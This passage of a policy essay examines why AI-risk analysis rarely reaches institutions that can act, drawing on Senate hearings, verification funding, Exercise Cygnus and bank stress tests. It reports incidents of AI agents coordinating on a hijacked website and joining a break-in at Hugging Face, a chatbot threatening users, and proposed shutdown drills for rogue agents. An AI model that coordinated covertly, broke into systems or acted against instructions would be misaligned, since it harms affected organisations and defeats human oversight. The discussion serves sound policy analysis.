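A reader can also consider a source's motives, though these are a poor guide to how much the source knows. Half of the Swiss respondents had little or no trust in technology companies, but these companies are often the only ones that know what their newest models can do. It makes sense to believe them when they admit something that hurts their business, and to want outside confirmation when they offer reassurance.

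If the experts are still divided, the reader can check whether their disagreement affects the decision. Someone might support a rule to track AI chips whether the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent, but support a research ban only at the higher figure. That person needs to follow the argument about extinction risk only if somebody is proposing the ban.

### What a score conceals

Busy readers may prefer a numerical score. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that scores AI policies on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a rubric, a weighted list of things to look for. In the safety rubric, for example, testing requirements count for 25 percent and whistleblower protection for 10 percent.

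The tool splits a document into overlapping passages of 200 words and uses a language model to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It does the same for each line of the rubric, finds the passage closest in meaning to that line, and bases the score on how close the match is.

Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts for about half an hour each. In response to their comments, the team renamed two attributes and linked each score to the relevant passages. But the experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the team set them using its own judgement, the interviews and an analysis of what 91 existing policies emphasise. One expert suggested adding a line about enforcement to every rubric. The safety rubric still has none, though whether a law works often depends on enforcement.

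The team then gave the same rubrics to six commercial language models. On the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the team's tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 generally spread their scores more widely, while DeepSeek-V3.2 often gave zero to everything except the main subject. Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models identify the main subject but miss the secondary provisions.

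The tool has the opposite problem. It gave the AI section of an American defence bill 49 for antitrust, one point less than it gave the competition law, so Gemini is more useful for telling which of the two is about competition. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their method may push scores towards the middle.

They also say that the scores measure how relevant a text is to a subject, not whether the policy would work. The tool can't distinguish between passages that require something, restrict it or grant an exemption from it, so a bill that banned independent audits could score well on audits. The superintelligence treaty would probably get a high score for its inspections, but the score would not reflect the fact that the country under suspicion can veto them. The scores are most useful for finding which passages to read, especially among hundreds of bills.

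### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot's summary carries a similar risk. It might accurately report that the treaty gives inspectors access within 24 hours, but leave out the consensus rule because it is in a different paragraph. The reader would then think the treaty guarded well against cheating. Another model might emphasise something else, as the six models did when they scored the same laws. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in that test now have more capable successors, but these still have to leave things out of a summary, and the reader can't see what was omitted.

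Asking a chatbot specific questions is safer than asking it for a summary. A reader could ask, "If China is accused of cheating, which articles apply, and who can block each step?", and then read those articles. It also helps to ask for the exact wording behind each claim, to ask another company's chatbot what the first one missed, and to have one of them argue against the proposal. The companies that make these chatbots would lose business under the treaty, which is a good reason to check the quotations, though it doesn't show that the chatbots are biased against it.

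## Why does analysis of AI risk often fail to reach institutions that can act?

Even when readers judge a proposal sound, only someone with power can adopt it, and most AI analysis never reaches such a person. On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census that putting AI systems in charge of building their own successors was "a recipe for disaster". The subcommittee's members can hold hearings and propose laws, but they can't order an AI company to slow down. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that they had also invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, who declined to appear.

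### Where advice gets stuck

Sometimes no institution is responsible for the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar apparently think this is true of superintelligence. Their bill would ban it permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

An office may be responsible for acting on a risk but lack the legal power, money or staff to do it, like New York's AI office, which has a single full-time hire. Its leaders may also gain nothing by acting, since an official who spends money to prevent a disaster gets blamed for the cost and gets little credit if the disaster doesn't happen. Analysts have a similar incentive problem. The AI Futures Project suspects that people rarely test their own proposals with scenarios because they might find something embarrassing, and rarely test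 their rivals' because it is a lot of work for little benefit in a debate.

Good advice can also arrive at the wrong time. In early September 2026, news broke that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess until September 14. Some advice is in a form that only other analysts can use. A congressional aide may like a fifty-page scenario but be unable to act on it without a paragraph to put in a bill.

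Some dispute that Washington ignores AI risk. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* argues that defence strategists, technology executives and rich foundations already dominate the debate with hypothetical disasters, while current harms get too little attention. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* offers some evidence for the first claim. It describes a House hearing at which one member called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and another said he was writing an "AGI Safety Act".

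But getting attention is much easier than getting a decision, because a senator who agrees with a witness may not control what the Senate votes on. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Hawley chaired the hearing at which Kokotajlo spoke, but his support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

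### Who would pay for verification equipment?

Public funding for verification technology is a good recommendation to trace through the American government because it should be one of the easier ones to adopt. Plan A and the superintelligence treaty both need equipment for monitoring data centres, and engineers can start on it before anyone signs an agreement. Several offices could pay for some of the work.

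| Office | What it can already do | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Fund prototypes quickly through flexible contracts | A programme manager has to see a military use |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Fund technology for checking nuclear agreements, and test it in national laboratories | Its job is nuclear security, not AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Test AI models and develop voluntary standards | It is small and doesn't build hardware |
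| Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce | Attach conditions to licences for exporting chips | It can require a device but isn't set up to invent one |
| National Science Foundation | Give grants to university researchers | The work may end with a published paper |

No AI agreement exists, so none of these offices is responsible for checking one. The nuclear agency has the most relevant experience. In the late 1990s, American and Russian specialists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on ways to confirm that a container held weapons material without revealing secrets about the weapon. Inspectors at a data centre would similarly need to check compliance without revealing model weights. Congress could extend the US nuclear agency's mission to AI chips with a short provision in the annual defence bill.

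The money would probably come late. The American budget year starts on 1 October, and agencies begin planning for it about eighteen months ahead. Plan A was published in July 2026, so its recommendations would normally have their first real chance of funding in the budget year that begins in October 2027. If development then took one to two years, the equipment would be ready between October 2028 and October 2029. That is just in time for the deal in the story, but a year or more too late if AI automates its own research in 2027. Congress also often starts the budget year with a stopgap law that continues existing spending and generally prohibits new programmes. DARPA might be able to act sooner, because it could redirect some of the money it already has.

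Equipment that shows what a data centre is doing could be useful even to a DARPA manager who may not care about a treaty that might never exist. It would also help the government find smuggled chips, or learn whether a Chinese company is training a model on rented computers abroad. People who would never sign Plan A want to know these things. Senator Tom Cotton, a China hawk, introduced a bill in 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia would be harder to win over, at least if the equipment could also disable chips. In August 2025, it publicly rejected building kill switches or backdoors into its products.

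However, promoting verification as a way to catch China could make it unusable for a treaty, because Chinese inspectors have little reason to trust a device that the Pentagon designed in secret. The funding should therefore require a design that both countries can examine, which the nuclear agency understands better than DARPA does. DARPA could sensibly start the first prototypes now, and the nuclear agency could take over once Congress gives it the authority.

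The people who write spending bills need a short request that specifies an account, an amount, and what engineers would deliver by what date, rather than a scenario covering the next fourteen years. A working prototype would probably persuade them more than another report, and private donors can pay for one without anybody's permission. Scott Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

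Kokotajlo didn't ask for this money in his five-minute statement to the senators. According to his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he recommended much more transparency from AI companies and a shift of compute away from AI research. He said research takes about half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested perhaps reducing that share to 10 percent. Both measures would do more to slow the race than a research grant, but they require Congress to overrule some very rich companies. A senator who couldn't get either through might still have got a modest sum for prototypes into a spending bill.

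### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 interview, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and that the subject worried him. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause.

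It is hard to find any policy that followed from this. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which prioritized faster innovation and fewer regulations. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported that Vance said at a White House briefing in May 2026 that Trump "wants us to be pro-innovation". By September he was telling a Christian podcaster that there was "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this remark with the administration's support for deregulation.

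Axios reported in July 2026 that the administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety, but that was fifteen months after *AI 2027* appeared, and the models had become far more capable in the meantime. Vance may have argued for caution in private, but a vice president runs no agency and has no budget of his own for acting on a scenario.

*AI 2027* may even have strengthened the argument for racing. In the scenario, China steals an American model and follows close behind, and Vance doubted a pause because China might keep going. Richard Ngo has criticised the group for reinforcing the idea of a race. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the group used this framing to fit what policymakers already believed, but that Ngo may be right. If he is, a framing meant to help Washington accept the analysis also made it easier to conclude that the United States should race.

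### Whom was Plan A for?

Plan A was written by people who say they know AI better than politics. They tried to make the plan suit officials. Alexander writes that they moved a discussion of how to auction galaxies out of the main text in case it put off "fancy Washington policymakers". He also says someone warned him not to call the citizen's dividend a universal basic income. Readers still asked who the plan was for. One thought it was too strange for anyone who works in ordinary politics. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and that it would make its writers more likely to be asked for advice.

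The second reader was probably closer to the truth. Kokotajlo testified less than twelve weeks after Plan A was published, but the hearing was about rogue AI agents, and its main example was the breach at Hugging Face. He might well have been invited without Plan A. Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra didn't need a scenario to brief senators. Sanders arranged for them to give a private briefing to members of both parties on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

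At Kokotajlo's hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Plan A devotes more effort to this objection than to any other, and answers it with an agreement that includes inspections. Either the senators hadn't heard this answer or it hadn't persuaded them. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted the premise. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents run wild in its own economy. His argument takes one sentence and needs no supplements, which may make it more useful in a hearing than Plan A's answer.

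Kokotajlo has become slightly more hopeful. On the Lawfare podcast, recorded on 3 August, the host said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face breach, and had cut his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. He also described a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies said governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate on it internationally. He was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

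So a security breach, rather than the reception of the plan, seems to have changed the estimate. Plan D lost ten percentage points but Plan A gained only three, so Kokotajlo must have given the other seven to other outcomes, such as a national slowdown or a shutdown. Plan A's rise from 15 to 18 percent is too small to mean much anyway, since nobody can estimate the odds of such a treaty that precisely.

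### Britain's pandemic exercise

Sometimes an institution runs the test itself and still doesn't use the result. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare an example from 1942. Before the Battle of Midway, Japanese officers played out their attack plan, and the officer playing the Americans put his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. In fact the Americans knew, and they did roughly what the officer had done.

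Exercise Cygnus is a better-documented example. For three days in October 2016, around 950 people from the British government, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups acted out the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The report, finished in July 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. One of its 22 detailed lessons concerned a plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, because local officials doubted that care providers could cope.

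The government did not release the report until October 2020, more than three years after officials had finished it and seven months after the first lockdown began. The Guardian had published a leaked copy that May. Before the government's release, hospitals had discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes within a month, many without a Covid test.

The exercise led officials to set up a board to work on the lessons and to draft an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. But the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that they had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons when the pandemic came, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had failed to learn enough from its exercises and from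 earlier outbreaks.

Cygnus avoided most of the usual obstacles. The departments that took part had the responsibility and power to prepare for pandemics, and they had commissioned the advice themselves more than three years before COVID-19. But they had no reason to keep working on the lessons once something more urgent came up. Outsiders didn't have the list of lessons, so they couldn't ask about the unfinished ones. Earlier publication might have warned the people who ran care homes, and an outsider might have asked why a country with a detailed flu plan had planned so little for other diseases.

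The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It wanted governments to publish the findings of any civil emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevented it. It also recommended an independent body, set up by law, to assess how well prepared the country is. An AI exercise for officials, like those RAND runs, could follow the same timetable. The organisers could remove anything secret and still publish who had promised to do what.

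### A test that cost ten banks $75 billion

The American bank stress tests of 2009 led to action within months. That February, investors didn't know which large banks were close to failing, so they distrusted all of them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, against two scenarios. One followed economists' forecasts for 2009 and 2010, and the other assumed a deeper recession.

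The test measured whether each bank would have enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the government have to. After two years of the bad scenario, a bank's common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, had to equal at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity. It loses $50 billion in the scenario and earns $20 billion, which leaves $30 billion of common equity. It needs $40 billion (4 percent of $1,000 billion), so it has to raise $10 billion.

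On 7 May, the regulators published the results for every bank by name. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, of which Bank of America needed nearly $34 billion. The ten banks had a month to present a plan and until November to carry it out. Nine succeeded, but the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, had to take more money from the Treasury.

Regulators already had legal power over these banks. They also had an agreed unit of measurement, so they could translate a recession scenario into the amount of capital a bank needed to raise. Because the results were published, investors would punish a bank that did nothing. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital a bank couldn't raise, but it would take a stake in the bank in return, which executives very much wanted to avoid. That promise also made it safe for regulators to publish bad news, since a bank that failed the test wouldn't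 automatically collapse.

The scenario wasn't especially good. Its bad case assumed that unemployment would average 8.9 percent in 2009, but the actual average was 9.3 percent. The Wall Street Journal reported that some banks had also persuaded regulators to reduce their estimated shortfalls. When a test has consequences, people will argue about its design, and AI companies would surely do the same.

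No federal regulator can examine an AI company whenever it likes. METR got six days at OpenAI's premises to investigate one of several incidents, which Kokotajlo compared to investigating a death at Jurassic Park while being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that escaped. There is also no agreed measure of danger, as the argument over perplexity shows, and no obvious equivalent of bank capital. A bank that fails a stress test can raise money. If an AI company's model might deceive its staff, it is less clear what the company should add, and its only option may be to stop using the model.

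A narrower test could still use the same method. A regulator could give every large developer the same scenario, in which a thousand of the developer's agents start cooperating against instructions, and measure how long the developer's staff take to notice and shut the agents down. The regulator could publish the times, and a company that exceeded a legal time limit would have a month to present a plan. Congress would first have to give a regulator the authority to do this.

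This wouldn't work for Plan A as a whole, because the plan depends on what governments do. The regulators in 2009 tested banks they didn't run, but in Cygnus the government tested itself and then decided what to do about its own failures. The inquiry's independent body would be able to criticise a government but not fine it.

### Official scenarios and state laws

The British government's AI scenarios did reach officials, since the Government Office for Science made them for departments to use. The government used them most visibly in 2023, when it published the first set alongside its discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute the same week. The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had promised £100 million that April, so there is little reason to credit the scenarios.

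Departments may have used the scenarios to change other policies, but outsiders usually can't tell because officials advise ministers in confidence. A department could fix this by publishing a sentence or two when it stress tests a policy, saying in which scenario the policy did badly and what the department changed as a result. The Government Office for Science would also learn which of its scenarios were useful.

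American states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois all require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Scenarios like *AI 2027* don't seem to have prompted these laws. California's legislature passed its first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators were already considering the bills that became California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

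SB 53 shows one way that analysis can get into law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It relied mostly on history, including what tobacco and oil companies had known and hidden, but it also accepted modelling and simulations as evidence. Senator Scott Wiener then added transparency requirements to SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. Newsom had asked for the advice himself, it came while a suitable bill was open for amendment, and it would have been awkward for him to veto a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

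Scenarios probably had some indirect influence on these laws, since a rule about losing control of a model only makes sense to a legislator who has imagined that happening. But no one can trace that influence, and people were imagining loss of control long before anyone used the term "scenario scrutiny".

### How much evidence to require first

Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047 by saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. This is a common objection to acting on scenarios, since they describe things that haven't happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of it. The investor Martin Casado wants no new kind of regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability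 of a catastrophe isn't meaningful because there is no past data to check the estimate against. In a 2024 article on evidence-based policy, seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies know the most about their own failures and have little reason to publish them. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a long run of success can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

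They also argue that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and oil companies did. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies that their article didn't disclose. The omission deserves criticism, but it doesn't show that the article was wrong. The tobacco comparison also has a weakness, because by 1965 the industry was denying a great deal of scientific evidence that smoking caused cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would escape human control.

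The events of 2026 support what Casper and colleagues say about secrecy. Irwin quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the German website for weeks and "kept it under wraps". At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents there have been, because companies may never report them. The Hugging Face breach also produced the kind of evidence sceptics had asked for. According to Liu, Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in. Outsiders know these numbers because METR got a few days' access to one incident.

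The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for such rules. The seventeen researchers object mainly to policies that commit governments heavily, and they also called for incident reporting. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the group that advised Newsom, and that group recommended much of what Casper and colleagues had wanted.

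Policies should require more evidence the more expensive and harder to undo they are. A reporting law or a prototype monitoring device should need very little, because the worst likely outcome is some wasted money, while a worldwide ban on AI research should need a lot. A temporary halt is a difficult case in between, because it is expensive but reversible, and the disaster it might prevent would be very harmful and irreversible. A government that waits for a loss of control before ordering a halt may act too late, so it makes more sense to decide beforehand which warning signs would be enough.

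### Waiting for a crisis

Plan A could have proposed something that Congress might pass this year, but it didn't. One critic, the blogger Dave Friedman, argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it stipulates the political change that the policy depends on. He is right about the test, because the scenario stipulates the president's choice. In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz answers the objection that the plan will never happen with "Not with that attitude", but this doesn't explain how to get the votes.

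Alexander borrows a better defence from the economist Milton Friedman, which is that major political change happens in a crisis, when people reach for whatever plausible plan is ready. For example, in early 2001, a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, recommended a national homeland security agency. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, after the September 11 attacks made the idea urgent. The bill that British officials drafted after Cygnus went unused for about as long, and Parliament then passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction.

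Neither example shows that the plan people turn to in a crisis will be a good one. Many critics blamed the new department for weakening the federal disaster agency before Hurricane Katrina. A crisis can also differ from the one a government planned for, as when Covid struck a government with a flu plan. And the argument holds only if there is time to act after the crisis begins. A pandemic lasts for years, but an intelligence explosion might be over in months, and a misaligned system might not cause any visible crisis until it was too powerful to stop.

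The Hugging Face breach tested the theory on a small scale. Plan A had come out the same month, so a comprehensive plan was ready. At the hearing, Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, and Sanders had already proposed a ban. Nobody in Congress took up a treaty with China. Liability and bans were familiar ideas that a senator could explain in a sentence and write into a bill without another country's agreement. The AI Futures Project adjusted quickly. On 5 August, less than four weeks after Plan A came out, it published tentative proposals for regulating American AI companies.

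People can prepare for a crisis while working within present politics, because different parts of a plan can be ready at different times. Congress could fund monitoring equipment now. Someone could also draft a law that would pause the largest training runs, name the official who would enforce it, and keep the draft until it is needed. British officials could update their flu bill for a coronavirus because they had already drafted it. Plan A is a story with supplements, so a president who wanted to use it in an emergency would first need lawyers to turn it into orders and legislation.

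Someone also has to keep such a plan up to date. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project said it expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, but in the story it had published in July, the two countries don't sign until 2029. A small nonprofit can revise its story, but it can't keep a draft law current as the chips, the companies and the powers of federal agencies change. That is a job for a small permanent office, perhaps in the Commerce Department or on the National Security Council staff.
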